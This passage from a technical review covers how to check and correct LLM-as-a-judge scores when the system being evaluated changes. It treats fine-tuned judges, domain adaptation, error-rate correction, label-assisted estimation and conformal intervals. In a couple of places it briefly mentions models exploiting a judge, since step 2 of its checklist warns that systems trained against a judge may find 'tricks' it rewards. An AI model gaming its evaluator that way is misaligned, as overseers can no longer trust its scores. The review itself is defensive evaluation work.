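| PandaLM 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Auto-J 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 |

The fine-tuned judges came close to GPT-4 on their own test sets and usually fell further behind on the other test sets. The questions, generators and raters all differ between these sets. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for JudgeLM's set, which inflates the scores of both GPT-4 and JudgeLM on that set.

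Some of the worst failures came from using a judge in a format it wasn't trained on, not from new generators. Prometheus, a judge trained to grade one answer at a time, scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test set when asked to compare two answers. It scored 54.2% when it graded each answer separately and the researchers compared the grades.

The fine-tuned judges also did badly when the wrong answer looked better, for example because it was longer or more fluent. On four sets of such answer pairs, their accuracy ranged from 17% to 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4's ranged from 64% to 77%. These judges would have favored a new system that writes polished but wrong answers.

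Huang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a general model into a classifier for one task. Changing the prompt to ask about a particular quality, such as factual accuracy, made little difference to the verdicts of two of the judges.

Newer evidence is more favourable to fine-tuning, at least when the task stays the same. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained on weaker generators kept most of their gains when they graded stronger ones. Small fine-tuned judges have also overtaken the general models of 2024 on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. In the results that Wang and colleagues collected, Skywork-Critic, a fine-tuned 8B judge, scored 89.0%, compared with 84.6% for a prompted GPT-4o. In the 2026 contest on emotional speech, most of the trained metrics beat a prompted Gemini 3 Flash.

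In the 2025 translation contest, by contrast, a prompted GPT-4.1 clearly beat the fine-tuned COMET-22 at ranking systems. GPT-4.1 is also far larger and newer, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Developers do face this choice, though, because they can switch a prompted judge to a better model as soon as one is released, while a fine-tuned judge needs new training.

Fine-tuning therefore looks like the better choice when a developer has good labels and only the generator will change. Prompting a strong model is safer if the task, the grading format or the kinds of error may also change.

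### Using the new system's outputs without labels

Continual training can update an old judge, but it needs labels for the new system's answers. The answers themselves are cheap. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose a method called DIAL that uses labelled pairs from the old system and unlabelled outputs from the new one. It minimizes

loss = preference loss on old pairs + λ × W(old features, new features)

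The features are the reward model's internal representations of the outputs. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other.

DIAL estimates W by training a second small network, called a critic, to give old answers higher values than new ones. The estimate is the critic's average value for old answers minus its average for new ones. A limit on how fast the values can change between similar features keeps this difference from being exaggerated. The language model is then trained to produce features that shrink the difference, while the preference loss keeps good and bad old answers apart. If this works, good new answers have features close to those of good old ones and get similar scores.

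Only one of the experiments changed the generator alone. It used XSTest, a set of prompts that a chatbot should either answer or refuse. Some of them only sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kill" a Python process. Wu and Choudhury trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts for 20 rounds. After each round, they collected the model's new responses and used DIAL to adapt the reward model to them.

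The policy improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is direct evidence that unlabelled outputs can help a judge keep up with a changing policy. But the task is small and has only two correct behaviours, and the comparison doesn't include a reward model retrained on fresh labels.

The other tests change the language, style or length of the text. The table includes a reward model trained on labels from the new data, as a rough upper limit.

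| Change | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels from the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English posts to machine translations (accuracy) | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Posts rewritten formally to the originals (accuracy) | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Short arguments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL closed the whole gap for translations, where the content stayed the same, but only a small part of it for essays. It may work best when a new system's outputs are similar in content but different in style.

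DIAL could also do harm when the new system is better than the old one. Suppose half of the old outputs are good and 80% of the new ones are. If DIAL perfectly matched the distributions of old and new representations and the judge still separated the old outputs correctly, the judge would rate half of the new outputs as bad. Only 20% are bad, so it would underrate at least 30% of the new outputs. Wu and Choudhury set λ to only 0.01, which limits how strongly training pushes towards a perfect match, and they acknowledge that the method can align the wrong groups.

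GRAM's practice stage is another way to use unlabelled outputs. Wang and colleagues used 5,000 labelled pairs to adapt it to judging summaries. Accuracy was 67.4% when the practice data contained no summaries and 74.7% when it consisted entirely of summaries. The experiment changed the task, so it is only indirect evidence that practising on a new generator's outputs would help.

### More generators in the training data

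A judge trained on one generator can learn patterns specific to that generator, as the RLHFlow reward model that favoured short solutions may have done. With ten generators, a pattern that predicts quality in one generator's outputs may not do so in another's, so training more strongly favours patterns that hold across all ten. The judge could still learn a misleading pattern that all ten share.

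There is little direct evidence for this. A clean test would train two judges from the same base model, with the same questions and number of labels, one on answers from a single generator and the other on answers from ten. It would then test both on answers from systems absent from both training sets.

Huang and colleagues tested JudgeLM, which was trained on answers from 11 models, and PandaLM, which was trained on answers from five. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's test set, whereas PandaLM trailed JudgeLM by 16 points on JudgeLM's. The number of models may not explain this gap, because the two judges also had different base models and training questions. GPT-4 labelled both JudgeLM's training data and its test set, while PandaLM learned from GPT-3.5's labels, so PandaLM may have lost points simply for disagreeing with GPT-4.

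Other results suggest that the kind of generator matters as well as the number. Singh and colleagues' judges benefited from training on outputs from stronger generators, and the caption metric LCEval benefited from including outputs from bad ones. Training on ten similar chat models might therefore help less than training on three that differ in strength and training method.

In many public datasets, the responses typically come from models that are outdated or don't match the one being trained, according to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Adding responses from more old models would make such a dataset more varied, but it still wouldn't contain the errors of current systems.

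## How can a judge's scores for a new system be checked and corrected?

The safest way to correct a judge's scores for a new system is to label a random sample of that system's outputs. A correction learned on old systems needs no new labels, but it assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new system. If the rates differ, the correction can make the scores less accurate.

### A correction that backfires

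Suppose a judge accepts 90% of old systems' right answers and rejects 90% of their wrong ones. A new system is right 60% of the time, and the judge still accepts 90% of its right answers. But its mistakes are harder to spot, as those of stronger generators often are, so the judge rejects only 70% of them. The judge accepts 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of the new system's answers.

The standard correction uses the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), both 90% on the old systems:

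corrected accuracy = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

With the old rates, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 70%, which is ten points too high, while the uncorrected 66% was only six points too high. With the judge's actual rates on the new system, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 60%, which is correct.

The formula comes from epidemiology, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that it still works when the new system is more or less accurate than the old ones, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. If the judge in the example still rejected 90% of wrong answers, it would accept 58% of all answers, and the correction would return 60%. The paper also tests the method on chat comparisons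 that people had voted on, but the labeled responses came from the same models being evaluated, so the test doesn't show whether error rates are the same for a new model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the error that results when they don't:

error = [accuracy × change in TPR − (1 − accuracy) × change in TNR] / (old TPR + old TNR − 1)

In the example, this is [0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × (−0.2)] / 0.8 = 0.1. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A weak judge makes the error larger. If the old rates had been 70% and 70%, J would be 0.4, and the same 20-point fall in TNR would cause an error of 20 points instead of 10.

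### An old correction on a new model

Fiedler tested whether a judge's error rates on one model can be used to correct its scores for another, using Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and used them to correct both models' scores, as a developer might do with an existing model and a new one.

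The table shows the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge. The estimates are medians over many resamplings, so the last column isn't always the exact difference between the other two.

| | Gemma 3 (new) | Qwen 2.5 (old) | Gemma's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Share the judge accepted | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 |
| Corrected with error rates from Qwen | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 |
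| Corrected with labels on each model | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates turned a modest underestimate of Gemma's accuracy into an absurdly low one. The formula also failed with error rates measured on Gemma's own answers. The judge's J on Gemma was only 0.09, and the 95% interval for Gemma's accuracy ran from 0% to 100%.

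The last row uses a different method, explained below. It was the only one to put Gemma ahead, but it overestimated the lead. Its 95% interval (5.9 to 23.7 points) just excluded the true value. This may have been an unlucky sample, since Fiedler split the questions into labelled and test sets only once.

Fiedler recommends checking J on each model, and whether it differs between models, before using a shared correction. This check would have caught the biology failure, but it is less useful for the engineering questions, where the difference in J was small enough to be chance. On those questions, Mistral Large rejected 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's, and the shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Because J adds the true positive rate (TPR) and the true negative rate (TNR), a higher TPR can partly hide a lower TNR, so it is better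 to compare each rate between models separately.

### Using a few labels on the new system

Label-assisted estimation, also known as prediction-powered inference, doesn't use the old systems at all. The judge scores all of the new system's outputs, and people label a random sample of them:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (label − judge's score) on the labelled outputs

Suppose the judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. People label 100 of these and find that 57 are right, while the judge accepted 64 of the same 100. The judge's acceptance rate on the sample was 7 points too high, so subtracting 7 points from 66% gives an estimate of 59%. The labels alone would give 57%. The judge's verdicts help because it accepted 64% of the sample but 66% of the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse.

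This estimate is right on average whatever errors the judge makes, as long as the sample is random. But if the judge is poor, its noise can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. The tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average label + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

With λ = 1 this is the same as the first formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. If judge scores are unlimited, the best λ is the covariance of labels and judge scores divided by the variance of the judge scores. The variance of the estimate is then approximately

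Var(Y)(1 − ρ²) / n

Here Y is the label, ρ is the correlation between labels and judge scores, and n is the number of labels. Without a judge, the variance would be Var(Y) / n. If ρ = 0.7, then 1 − ρ² = 0.51, and 100 labels with a judge give the same variance as 100 / 0.51, or about 196, labels without one. If the judge scores only 1,000 outputs, the equivalent number is about 180.

In the opening example, ρ is 0.62 on the new system, so 100 labels combined with the judge's scores give an estimate as precise as 163 labels alone would. If the judge had kept its old error rates, the estimate would be as precise as one from 271 labels. The judge's lower accuracy therefore makes the estimate less precise but no longer biases it.

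Error-rate correction is less dependable even when all the labels come from the new system. Lee and colleagues compared it with using the same number of labels for a plain human evaluation. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be more precise than the human evaluation. When both are 90%, it is more precise only if the system's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%. Error-rate correction is attractive mainly because one set of labels can be used for many systems, but this reuse also makes it risky.

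### Why a judge can at best halve the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* derives a limit on how many labels a judge can save when each output is right or wrong, the judge gives a right-or-wrong verdict, and the labelled outputs are a random sample. In this setting, no unbiased method that uses only the labels and verdicts is more precise than the tuned estimate.

The paper then proves that ρ² is at most 0.5 whenever

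50% ≤ judge's agreement with the labels ≤ system's accuracy

Since the saving depends on 1 − ρ², 100 labels can do the work of at most 200, however many outputs the judge scores.

High agreement between a judge and the labels can be worth little. If a system is right 90% of the time, someone who accepted every answer without reading it would agree with the labels 90% of the time. A judge that accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 45% of the wrong ones also has 90% agreement. Combined with this judge's scores, 100 labels estimate the system's accuracy only about as precisely as 121 labels would alone. Even if the judge never accepted a wrong answer, and had 90% agreement because it rejected some right ones, the equivalent would be only 180 labels.

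High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 true-or-false questions right and accepts only answers that match its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model B gets the same 80 right plus ten more. Two wrong answers to a true-or-false question always match, so the judge also accepts the 15 answers A gets wrong and the 10 B gets wrong. It scores A at 95 and B at 90, although their true scores are 85 and 90.

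The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply in several common situations:

- The judge is more accurate than the system, perhaps because checking is easier than solving or because it had good training data for the task. If it makes half as many errors as the system, the limit rises from two to four.
- The estimate is allowed some bias in return for less noise.
- People don't label a simple random sample. They might, for example, sample separately from outputs on which the judge is confident and outputs on which it isn't. In the paper's tests with strong models, this rarely changed the result, and the judge still saved less than half of the labels.
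- Labels from other systems are reused, which requires assumptions about how the judge's errors carry over.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the saving was usually well below the limit. It exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The saving increased slightly when judges gave probabilities instead of firm verdicts, but it still did not pass the limit for the strongest models.

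### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept some bias to get a steadier estimate from few labels. Their method jointly estimates how often the system fails, how often the judge flags a real failure and how often it flags a good output by mistake. It chooses the values that make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, while keeping the judge's error rates within certain bounds.

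The bounds come from labels on the system under evaluation. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 labelled failures, the method restricts the share of failures it flags to between about 67% and 87%. If it flagged 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%. These are 75% intervals, so each should miss the true rate about one time in four. Wider bounds would miss less often but would reduce noise less.

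The method lowered the average squared error by up to 9% compared with methods that treat all outputs alike. A version that uses separate error rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered it by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, fell by up to about 5% and 16%, respectively. The gains were largest when labels were scarcest.

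A developer could also take the bounds on the judge's error rates from older systems. But if the error rates on the new system fell outside those bounds, the estimate would be biased in the same way as the standard correction.

### Testing whether calibration carries over

A team comparing dozens of versions of a model may not want to correct the judge's scores for each one from scratch. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose calibrating the judge on one system and then testing whether the calibration holds for each of the others.

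In one method, evaluators first fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into expected labels, as von Däniken and colleagues did for translation metrics, but with labels from only one system. The curve can also account for response length, which helps if the judge overrates long answers. For each new system, evaluators label a small sample and compute the carry-over error, the average label minus the average converted score. If this error is clearly different from zero, they either recalibrate with labels from the new system or don't report an absolute score for it.

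The main experiment used 4,961 chat prompts and five systems. Calibration used responses from one of them, Llama 3.3 70B. The other four were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system instructed to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5 provided the labels.

The calibration passed the test for the first three systems but failed for the unhelpful one, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method therefore gave the unhelpful system no absolute score. That system's rank was still correct, because even its inflated score was the lowest of the five.

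In 50 repetitions, 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value. These intervals account for sampling error but not for the judge's bias, so adding more outputs only narrows them around the wrong value. Landesberg and Narayan's intervals, which also account for calibration error, contained the true value about 95% of the time. These figures exclude the unhelpful system.

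The results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. All three systems that passed were Llama models, and the one that failed was deliberately bad, so the experiment doesn't show how often calibration carries over to a strong model from another developer. It also treats GPT-5's scores as correct, so it can't detect errors that GPT-5 shares with the judge.

Calibration mattered more for absolute scores than for rankings. Raw judge scores already put 90.9% of system pairs in the right order, and the best calibrated version raised this to 94.4%.

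A calibration curve can also fail when the judge's error rates haven't changed. Suppose a judge with a TPR and TNR of 90% is calibrated on a system that is right half the time. On that system, 90% of accepted answers and 10% of rejected ones are right. On a new system that is right 80% of the time, the judge accepts 74% of answers, and the curve predicts an accuracy of 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 69%. This is 11 points too low, because a larger share of both the accepted and the rejected answers are right on the new system.

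Landesberg and Narayan found the same effect in an experiment on pairs of chat responses. The first response was better in 51% of the test pairs. Their estimate was 0.14 too low when the first response was better in only 30% of the calibration pairs, and 0.14 too high when it was better in 70%. Error-rate correction had almost no bias in either case, but its intervals were nine times as wide as theirs when that percentage was the same in the calibration and test pairs. New systems tend to be better than old ones, so this trade-off will come up often.

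They suggest 50 to 200 labels per system for the carry-over test, which is enough to find large problems. If the differences between labels and calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a test with 100 labels has an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point error. Detecting a two-point error just as reliably would take about 3,100 labels. The test also checks only the average error, so a judge that overrates code by ten points and underrates essays by ten could pass.

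Even if the test fails, adding the carry-over error to the calibrated average gives a label-assisted estimate for the new system. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate because this adjustment fixes only the average, but the average is often enough to compare systems.

### Intervals for single outputs

Conformal prediction gives a range of scores for each output, based on how far the judge's earlier scores were from the labels. The range indicates how much to trust the score of a single output, which correcting a system's average does not.

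For example, suppose people label 99 outputs on a five-point scale, and the 90th smallest difference between a label and the judge's score is 1.2 points. If the judge gives the next output 3.5, its range is 2.3 to 4.7. Ranges made this way contain the true label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the labelled outputs and the new one were equally likely to appear in any order.

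The ranges are often too wide to be much use. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B graded the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. When the ranges were meant to contain the human grade 90% of the time, they did so 94.7% of the time, but covered three of the five grades on average. With a target of 95%, they covered an average of 4.3 grades.

A new system can break exchangeability, for example by writing longer answers. Suppose a judge's score is off by at most one point on 95% of short answers and 70% of long ones. A range of one point either way then has 90% coverage for an old system whose answers are 80% short, but 75% for a new system whose answers are 80% long.

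Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by giving more weight to labelled outputs that resemble the new system's. Here each long answer would get a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each short one 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Real outputs differ in many ways besides length, so the weights are hard to estimate. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) addresses cases where the weights have no upper limit, which can arise when a new system often writes a kind of answer that the old one almost never wrote. In these cases, coverage can fall far below the target.

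*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (ICML 2026) proposes RoWCI for this problem. The method computes the weights from a small set of features that help explain the judge's errors, instead of from the full text of each output, so differences that don't affect the judge no longer distort the weights. In the paper's experiments, RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that of other calibration methods when the evaluated model, its way of responding or the topic changed.

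RoWCI's guarantee covers only differences captured by the features it uses. If the judge makes larger errors on the new system's outputs than on old outputs with the same features, reweighting the old labels cannot correct the range. A new kind of mistake would cause this problem, and detecting it would require labels on the new system's outputs.

The same problem arises when a judge supplies the reward for training. *Range-GRPO* (2026) uses RoWCI to give each unlabelled response a range of possible rewards instead of a single number, and adjusts the ranges as the policy changes.

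### A practical order of steps

1. Fix the judge and its prompt, then run it on all of the new system's outputs for the questions of interest.

2. Draw 100 of those outputs at random and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts. If developers used the judge to train the system or select its outputs, also label about 50 of the outputs it scored highest, to look for tricks. Leave these out of the average, because they aren't a random sample.

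3. Compute the judge's TPR and TNR on the new system separately. Treat them as a rough warning only. If 80 of the 100 answers are right, the TNR rests on 20 wrong answers, and a result of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points.

4. If a calibration from older systems exists, test whether it carries over, using 100 to 200 labels. If it passes, use it for rough screening. Don't rely on it to separate systems that are a few points apart.

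5. For any score that matters, use the tuned label-assisted estimate with labels from the new system. Add labels until the margin of error is small enough for the decision.

6. To compare two systems, have both answer the same questions, and label a sample from each. When computing the margin of error, resample whole questions so that each pair of answers stays together.

7. If single outputs need ranges, compute them from at least 100 labels on the new system. The true coverage of a 90% range will then typically be within about three points of its target.

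8. Report the raw score, the corrected score, the number of labels and which system they came from. Repeat the check when the system, the judge or the kind of question changes.

The table gives rough 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a system with a true accuracy of 60%. The margins apply when the judge has scored far more outputs than people have labelled.

| Labels on the new system | Labels alone | With a weak judge (ρ = 0.4) | With a good judge (ρ = 0.7) |
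|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.6 | ±12.4 | ±9.7 |
| 100 | ±9.6 | ±8.8 | ±6.9 |
| 200 | ±6.8 | ±6.2 | ±4.8 |
| 400 | ±4.8 | ±4.4 | ±3.4 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±2.8 | ±2.2 |

Close comparisons need many more labels. Even with the good judge, people would have to label about 2,400 outputs from each of two such systems to measure the gap between them to within two points. They would need fewer labels if the two systems tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.
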